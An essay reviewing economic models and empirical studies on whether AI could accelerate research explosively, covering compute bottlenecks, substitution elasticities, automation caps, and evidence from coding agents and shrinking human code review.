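The size of the effect is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues trained no model with more than 10^18 operations, so the 20,000-fold figure extrapolates their results to 100,000 times more computation. Their experiments leave out most improvements in training data, which Ho thinks account for a large part of software progress. In the year before he wrote, models also became more capable without much growth in training computation, which is hard to explain if new ideas help only at large scale. The results still made him think a software intelligence explosion was less likely.

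### Three uses for a chip

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, separate these limits by dividing computation into three roles. Training computation builds the final model, experimental computation tests ideas for better algorithms, and inference computation runs finished models, including the AI systems that do research. Any one of these could become a bottleneck even if the others did not.

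They show how training computation could do so with a deliberately extreme formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation used for training. If T is 100, improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Improving A from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips. In that case, if AI researchers quickly produced many better algorithms, the company would need more hardware to benefit from them.

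They also suggest why the past may exaggerate this danger. Companies expected to have ten times as much computation within a few years, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that work best at large scale. With a fixed stock of chips, they would look for methods that do more with small training runs, as university laboratories already do. This is reasonable, but nobody knows how many such methods exist.

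Inference makes the two inputs in Davidson's formula hard to separate, because a chip that runs an AI researcher supplies cognitive labour. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Chips used this way are not available for experiments, so a company with a fixed number of chips has to choose between running more AI researchers and running more experiments. More efficient software for running models would ease this choice by fitting more AI researchers onto each chip. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per attempt.

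Cunningham and colleagues estimate the overall return to research effort. Unlike Davidson, they do not choose a formula for how the inputs combine, because they think nobody understands the returns to intelligence well enough. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort, if effort includes both staff and experimental computation. Effort has therefore had to rise by about 1 per cent for each 1 per cent gain in efficiency to keep the pace steady. By Bloom and colleagues' estimates, the figure is about 0.2 per cent for computer chips and more than 3 per cent for the whole economy, so ideas seem to get harder to find more quickly in AI than in chips, and more slowly than in the economy as a whole. But the calculation rests on round numbers, and it describes years in which staff and computation grew together.

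### Which reading of the past fits

The growth of AI research is strong evidence against one version of the bottleneck argument, in which thinking and raw computation combine with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, the value Benjamin Jones uses for research in general. If the two have equal weights today, that value implies that unlimited extra researchers in 2012 would have made no measurable difference. Machine learning also passes Jones's test of whether progress exploded after an important step became vastly cheaper. That step is computation, and the field spends heavily on it, as weather forecasters do.

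The evidence is also consistent with two other readings. Thinking and chips may be weak complements or even substitutes, or thinking may be a strong complement to near-frontier experiments. These readings cannot be told apart because companies increased their staffs, their stocks of chips and the size of their biggest models at the same time. The near-frontier reading is slightly more plausible, since it explains why companies keep spending more on computation and fits the evidence that good ideas can often be shown to work only at scale. But its main statistical support depends on an assumed ratio.

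Forecasts based on different readings of the evidence are fairly close. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that the computation needed to train a model of given ability will fall 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. Ho expects strong bottlenecks and gives a similar event about a 15 per cent chance.

Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies settle the matter by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and experimental computation. A cheaper alternative is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. The answers would need to be very precise, because in Davidson's formula doubling the researchers alone makes progress 1.33 times as fast if σ is 0.5 and 1.41 times as fast if σ is 1. A tenfold increase would separate the two values much better, making progress 1.8 times as fast if σ is 0.5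 and 3.2 times as fast if σ is 1. A company could try this with AI systems as researchers long before it could hire that many people.

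## Whether the pattern carries over to cognitive work

Computers took over arithmetic, but people still decided what to calculate and how to interpret the results. An AI system that could also make those decisions would raise both machine productivity and the automation share, which is the fraction of research tasks that machines perform. Benjamin Jones's cap of 2.25 applies to machines that get better only at the tasks they already do, so it can't be used to estimate what such a system could achieve.

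### How automation raises the cap

In Jones's main example, people's tasks take up two thirds of the research budget. Suppose AI takes over a quarter of those tasks, and all the machines become perfect and free. The tasks left to people used to take up half of the budget. At σ = 0.5, the maximum speedup is the inverse square of that share, so research can become up to four times as fast. If AI takes over 90 per cent of people's tasks, the rest used to take up a fifteenth of the budget, and research can become up to 225 times as fast.

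Jones adds that gains this large are even harder to achieve if microscopes, telescopes and other equipment stay as they are. The table, calculated from his formulas, includes a case in which such equipment accounts for half of the spending on machines, which is a third of the budget.

| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Cap if all machines become perfect | Cap if half of the machine tasks don't improve |
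|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.44 |
| 25% | 4 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 9 | 4 |
| 75% | 36 | 9 |
| 90% | 225 | 18 |
| All | No limit | 36 |

The cap of 225 therefore depends on equipment improving as much as AI does. If a sixth of the budget goes to things that AI can't improve, even replacing every human researcher makes research at most 36 times as fast. That would still be far more than anyone could get from a faster computer.

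Jones defines "transformative" AI as AI that speeds up progress tenfold. At σ = 0.5, and with equipment improving too, even the best AI can't do this until it takes over about half of the human tasks. At 60 per cent, machines need to be about 100 times as productive as they are now, and at 80 per cent about ten times is enough. If σ is 0.67, the minimum share of tasks falls to about 30 per cent. Amodei has described a future AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Jones replies that the geniuses will not speed up research tenfold if more than half of the human tasks can't be done on a computer.

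Automating more tasks without improving the machines doesn't speed up research much either. In his example, machines do half of the tasks and account for a third of the spending, which at σ = 0.5 means they are four times as cost-effective as people. If they took over all the remaining tasks and were equally cost-effective there, research would be only 2.25 times as fast.

The record of past automation supports Jones's emphasis on new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that freezing automation in 1950 would have removed 87 per cent of later productivity growth in US private business. Freezing it in single industries in 1987 would have removed at least 57 per cent of later growth in motor vehicles, 50 per cent in retail and software, and 20 per cent in computer manufacturing. Computer manufacturing loses least because they attribute up to 9.0 of its 12.8 percentage points of yearly productivity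 growth to people improving at their tasks and to other sources, such as better products.

By one estimate, machines have taken over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks in private business each year, a rate that halves the human share roughly every 40 years. An AI that halved it in five years would automate tasks about eight times as fast, which has no precedent in the half-century of cheap computation.

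### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti's forecasts, 2.5 per cent growth by 2075 or infinite incomes around 2060, come from a model in which automation leads to more automation. A richer economy spends more on research, which improves machines faster than it improves people. Better machines then take over more tasks, which makes the economy richer still. In the slow forecast, machines improve at each task 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, the average gap for US private business since 1950. In the fast forecast, the gap is 9.5 points, as in computer manufacturing.

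Incomes in the slow forecast are only 13 per cent higher in 2060 than they would be with constant growth. Jones and Tonetti run this forecast three times, assuming that machines can eventually do everything, that 3 per cent of tasks always need people, or something in between. The three paths are almost identical for 75 years. In the fast forecast, growth starts at 4.2 per cent a year, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. This forecast has already proved too high, because the simulation starts in 2020 and the US economy has not sustained growth near 4.2 per cent since then.

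Whether growth eventually explodes depends largely on the automation rate. In Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula, the threshold is about 1.75 per cent of human tasks a year, and the rate for private business is 1.7 per cent. A tiny error in ChatGPT's estimate of past automation would therefore be enough to change which side of the threshold the economy appears to be on. But being slightly above the threshold changes almost nothing. By another of their rough formulas, an economy 5 per cent above it and growing at 2 per cent would take about a thousand years to explode. How much AI speeds up automation therefore matters much more than whether the economy is just above or just below the threshold.

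They also calculate what would happen if machines did all of today's cognitive work perfectly and for free, assuming this work accounts for a third of the economy. Output would rise by only 18 per cent at σ = 0.3, by 50 per cent at σ = 0.5 and more than threefold at σ = 0.75.

The 18 per cent figure assumes that nobody who used to do cognitive work takes another job. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and were as good at them as the people already there, the same model would give about 79 per cent. Many would be less capable in those jobs, so the true figure would be somewhere in between. Neither calculation allows for the research that free cognitive work would make possible.

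Coey objects that the simulations can't represent AI improving itself, because they have a single stock of ideas in which a better language model counts the same as a better tractor. He suggests adding digital workers as a separate input, which would grow with investment in AI instead of with population. This would relieve the main constraint in the model, the slow growth of human labour. He admits that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

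The blog Bayesian Investor argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. I think this is mostly right as a point about growth. Weak links slow the model's economy because people improve by only about 0.5 per cent a year. If the scarcest input were robots or power stations, an economy could build more of them, and the supply would grow quickly. But a shortage of robots would still limit output at any given moment.

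Jones and Tonetti list jobs that they expect people to keep for decades, including rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten and looking after a patient with dementia. The blog predicts that AI will beat people by about 2030 at whichever of these jobs the economy needs to grow. Its main evidence is METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI can complete, which it extends to physical work. That extension is weak, because software has no equivalent of physical problems such as a worn-out motor or a wall that isn't where the plans show it.

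### What more thinking cannot hurry

If AI did all of the agronomist's planning, her wheat would still take six months to grow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), one of the strongest statements of the optimistic case, accepts limits like this. It concedes that some experiments must happen in sequence, that people can't easily speed up drug trials, and that thinking is worth less without more laboratory equipment. It still concludes that AI will more likely than not bring a century of technological progress within a decade.

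Its example of slow approval is the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. A key meeting of advisers to the US drug regulator took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator has to give 15 days' public notice. A government could shorten that delay by changing a rule. But the trial could not have finished until enough volunteers had caught the disease.

The argument that AI could bring a century's progress in a decade rests on the quantity of research effort. The paper estimates that the thinking capacity of AI systems is growing about 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent. In its cautious scenario, research effort grows ten-million-fold in the ten years after AI matches human researchers. The paper calculates that about a 600-fold increase would be enough.

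That 600 is the product of two factors. Researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so making progress ten times as fast takes about 21.5 times the effort. Each advance also makes the next one harder, so effort has to grow by about 40 per cent a year to hold the faster pace, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade.

These figures come from treating research as pure thinking. The paper also includes physical inputs, giving them 30 per cent of the weight in research and thinking 70 per cent. It combines the two with a Cobb–Douglas function, so σ is 1. On that assumption, more thinking can always make up for a lack of laboratories. Making progress ten times as fast without any extra laboratories takes about 3.7 times as much thinking as it otherwise would, which is trivial when thinking is growing 25-fold a year.

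If σ is instead 0.5, with the same weights and laboratories, unlimited thinking would raise total research input only 3.3-fold, and progress would be about 2.5 times as fast after allowing for duplication. Unlimited thinking could make progress ten times as fast only if σ were above about 0.72.

At σ = 0.5, researchers would need about 6.5 times as many laboratories, field plots and trial patients to get started and 40 per cent more each year to keep going, or nearly 190 times as many as today by the end of the decade. The paper's conclusion about physical research therefore depends on an elasticity that it assumes rather than estimates.

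Its best reply is that AI would get much more out of each experiment. If experiments were the scarce input, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing the most useful ones and analysing the results. AI could also reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and direct people and later robots to run others in parallel. With this much help, an agronomist might learn as much from one season as she used to learn from twenty, but she would still have to wait several years to find out whether a new variety resists disease year after year.

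The paper also considers a more pessimistic model, in which researchers first do the work that is easiest to divide up, and each extra researcher adds less than the last. In that model, a ten-million-fold increase in research effort raises growth from 1.5 to nearly 20 per cent a year. That is still more than a tenfold acceleration, but the estimate leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and the paper concedes that its case is no longer clear once that is included.

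The paper also replies that overall progress is an average, so rapid gains in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow ones in medicine. It acknowledges in a footnote that this argument is subject to Jones's "double bottleneck", because spending shifts towards whatever improves slowly.

### Twenty times as many researchers

Since 1930 the effective number of researchers has grown about 20-fold while technology has improved at a roughly constant rate, so research productivity has fallen. The growth of the workforce is better evidence than the growth of computing on whether the pattern carries over to cognitive work, because the extra researchers could choose questions, design trials and notice odd results.

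A bottleneck appears when one input grows much faster than the others. The research workforce did not grow alone, so this is not further proof of bottlenecks. If twenty agronomists share a field that used to have one, most of them will be waiting for somewhere to plant, and extra agronomists will add little because land is scarce. But if each of the twenty has her own field, assistant and computer, and wheat yields still rise no faster than before, a shortage of land can't be the reason. Either the easy improvements have already been made, or the agronomists are duplicating each other's work.

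The historical data are much closer to the second case. Bloom and colleagues' count of effective researchers includes the money spent on fields, microscopes and buildings, so a 20-fold rise in the count means that total research spending has risen 20-fold relative to wages. Falling productivity is therefore evidence of diminishing returns to research as a whole, and gives little evidence about whether thinking can replace experiments.

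The historical record shows that research gets harder even when the added researchers can do every cognitive task and have equipment to match, so optimists can't dismiss it as being about calculators. But it doesn't show that abundant thinking would be wasted, as people who expect bottlenecks might argue, because in the past thinking never became abundant relative to everything else. The 600-fold requirement in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* already includes the growing difficulty of research. If AI effort grows as fast as the paper expects, diminishing returns alone would not prevent a large acceleration.

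AI researchers might also face milder diminishing returns than people did. As the profession grew, it probably had to recruit less able people, and the paper cites research by Ekerdt and Wu (2024) suggesting that this decline in average ability accounts for about half of the apparent duplication. Copies of an AI system don't get worse as their number grows. If half of the apparent duplication disappeared, making progress ten times as fast would take about 14 times the effort instead of 21.5.

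### Coding agents and the work around them

Software developers have used AI more heavily than almost anyone, and they leave a detailed record of what they produce. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. They combined the public record with Microsoft's data on which AI tools the developers used between 2022 and 2026. The tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that work alone on a task until it is finished.

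Developers choose when to adopt these tools, and may do so just as they start a busy project. To allow for this, the researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. They also ran the same test on coding tools without AI, and checked that adopters and their matches had followed similar trends before adoption.

| Output | After adopting all three kinds of tool |
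|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as much |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 times |

The gains shrink as the measure gets closer to a finished product. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as a chain of weak links, in which AI writes code quickly but people still have to review it, combine it and decide when to release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next. This would be a tighter bottleneck than the 0.5 Jones uses for research.

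The total gain alone can't identify σ. By the cap formula, perfect, free machines would bring a 30 per cent gain if they took over tasks worth 18 per cent of the cost at σ = 0.25, or 12 per cent at σ = 0.5. The estimate of 0.25 depends on how the gains shrink from stage to stage, and some of that shrinkage may have little to do with people. If AI writes longer code than a person would for the same purpose, 17 times as many lines doesn't mean 17 times as much work. Demirer and colleagues also have little information about quality, and if the extra code is worse, fewer projects will deserve a release.

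The study also tracked new apps in four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in all but one, which shows little change. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps find almost no users. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. Scientists face a similar limit if AI helps them write more papers than anyone has time to read.

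These results favour the view that the pattern carries over, even in a field that should be easy for AI because programmers can test most code in minutes and don't have to wait for anything to grow. But the study covers the early years of tools that keep improving, and the gains grew with each generation. Commits rose by about 40 per cent with autocomplete, 140 per cent with the first kind of agent added, and 180 per cent with all three tools. An earlier randomised trial, by Becker and colleagues in 2025, found that agents made experienced developers 19 per cent slower.

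*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company that told its developers to double their output, and shows what can happen when AI produces more work than people can handle at the next step. Pull requests per developer did not come close to doubling until April 2026, ten months after the announcement, which itself made little difference. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent on starting to use AI and then kept rising with use, to about 1.5 times its old level under the study's strictest controls. It doubled only after about nine months of use. Most of the gain came after the first three months.

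As the volume grew, each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. The company relied more on automated review, which soon covered more of the changes than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. If human review had been an unavoidable step, it would have held output down.

We can read this as the removal of a bottleneck, since machines took over the task that was holding up the work, as the case against transfer predicts. But the company may also have been doing less code review. An approval without comment can mean that the code was good or that nobody read it properly. If nobody read it properly, faults will appear later, and counting pull requests will have overstated the gain.

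*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds signs of less review in a wider set of 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests each quarter. By the end of the period, at least 17 per cent of pull requests showed traces of AI. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests without such traces, and the rate for those with traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the study weights its results by contributor, so it probably comes from a few very productive people.

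People reviewed less than 30 per cent of the changes from contributors whom the study calls "fleet operators". The rate had been about 50 per cent at the start of 2024, before coding agents were in use, so these contributors were already reviewed less than others. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on everybody's code, including code that showed no sign of AI, possibly because they had much more to read and less attention to give it.

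Research has steps that resemble code review, such as checking a proof, repeating an experiment or refereeing a paper. Jones expects laboratories to add such checks when they use AI, because a single mistake can ruin a project, and he thinks AI's ability to verify its own work may determine how many tasks it can take over. The software evidence suggests that people will skip much of the checking rather than let it slow them down.

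### AI research on a fixed stock of chips

The software that matters most to this debate is AI itself. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI ability on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They calculate that each extra point would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They roughly estimate that the gain since coding agents arrived has been 9 per cent per point. Over ten points, that would make research 2.4 times as productive, compared with four times at 15 per cent.

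The 9 per cent comes from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. If the gains shrink on the way to a finished model, as they did for finished apps, the true figure is lower. Cunningham and colleagues also find evidence that the figure has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They add that AI might get much better at improving its own test scores without getting much better at other useful work. In that case, faster AI research would be little evidence about research on drugs or wheat.

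Another approach is to measure the automation share directly. Jones points to PaperBench, a 2025 test in which AI systems tried to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, with the work divided into 8,316 steps that could be graded separately. The best system managed 21 per cent of the work. That figure is now old, and reproducing a paper does not involve choosing what to study.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates how fast the share of AI research tasks that AI can do is growing, rather than how large it is. It distinguishes this share from the amount of work AI gets out of each chip on those tasks. If only the work per chip improves, the tasks that still need humans limit progress. If only the share grows, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computation. Progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough.

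In this model, progress can accelerate without limit even though σ is 0.61, which creates bottlenecks, and people always keep some tasks. This is because the most that unlimited AI labour could achieve rises about sixfold each time the share of tasks that only people can do halves. A low σ therefore doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, as long as automation keeps advancing quickly.

Tadepalli expresses each requirement as a return that has to be above 1, meaning that doubling research effort more than doubles what it produces. He estimates a return of 3.45 for the share of tasks (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for work per chip (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 2.52). When he runs the model many times with values drawn from these ranges, progress keeps accelerating in 49 per cent of the runs.

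In these estimates, the return on the share of tasks is well above the level it needs to reach. If σ were 0.25, as Demirer and colleagues find for software, and Tadepalli's other numbers stayed the same, that return would still be about 1.8. The usual argument about bottlenecks would then be about the wrong constraint. Work per chip is the lower of the two returns in 80 per cent of his runs.

But his estimate of the share of tasks relies on METR's measure of the longest software task that an AI system completes half the time, which has doubled every four to seven months. He assumes that AI takes over research tasks from shortest to longest. Some short tasks may still be hard for AI, such as deciding which of two promising ideas should get a month on the company's chips. If a few such tasks are essential, the share of tasks left to humans will stop shrinking while METR's measure keeps rising.

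Tadepalli counts only the chips that run AI researchers, so his model can't show whether a shortage of computation for experiments would stop progress from accelerating. Within the model, the biggest unknown is how fast each chip's work is improving. Estimates of that rate differ about tenfold. Knowing it would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether progress keeps accelerating, compared with 24 per cent for knowing everything else.
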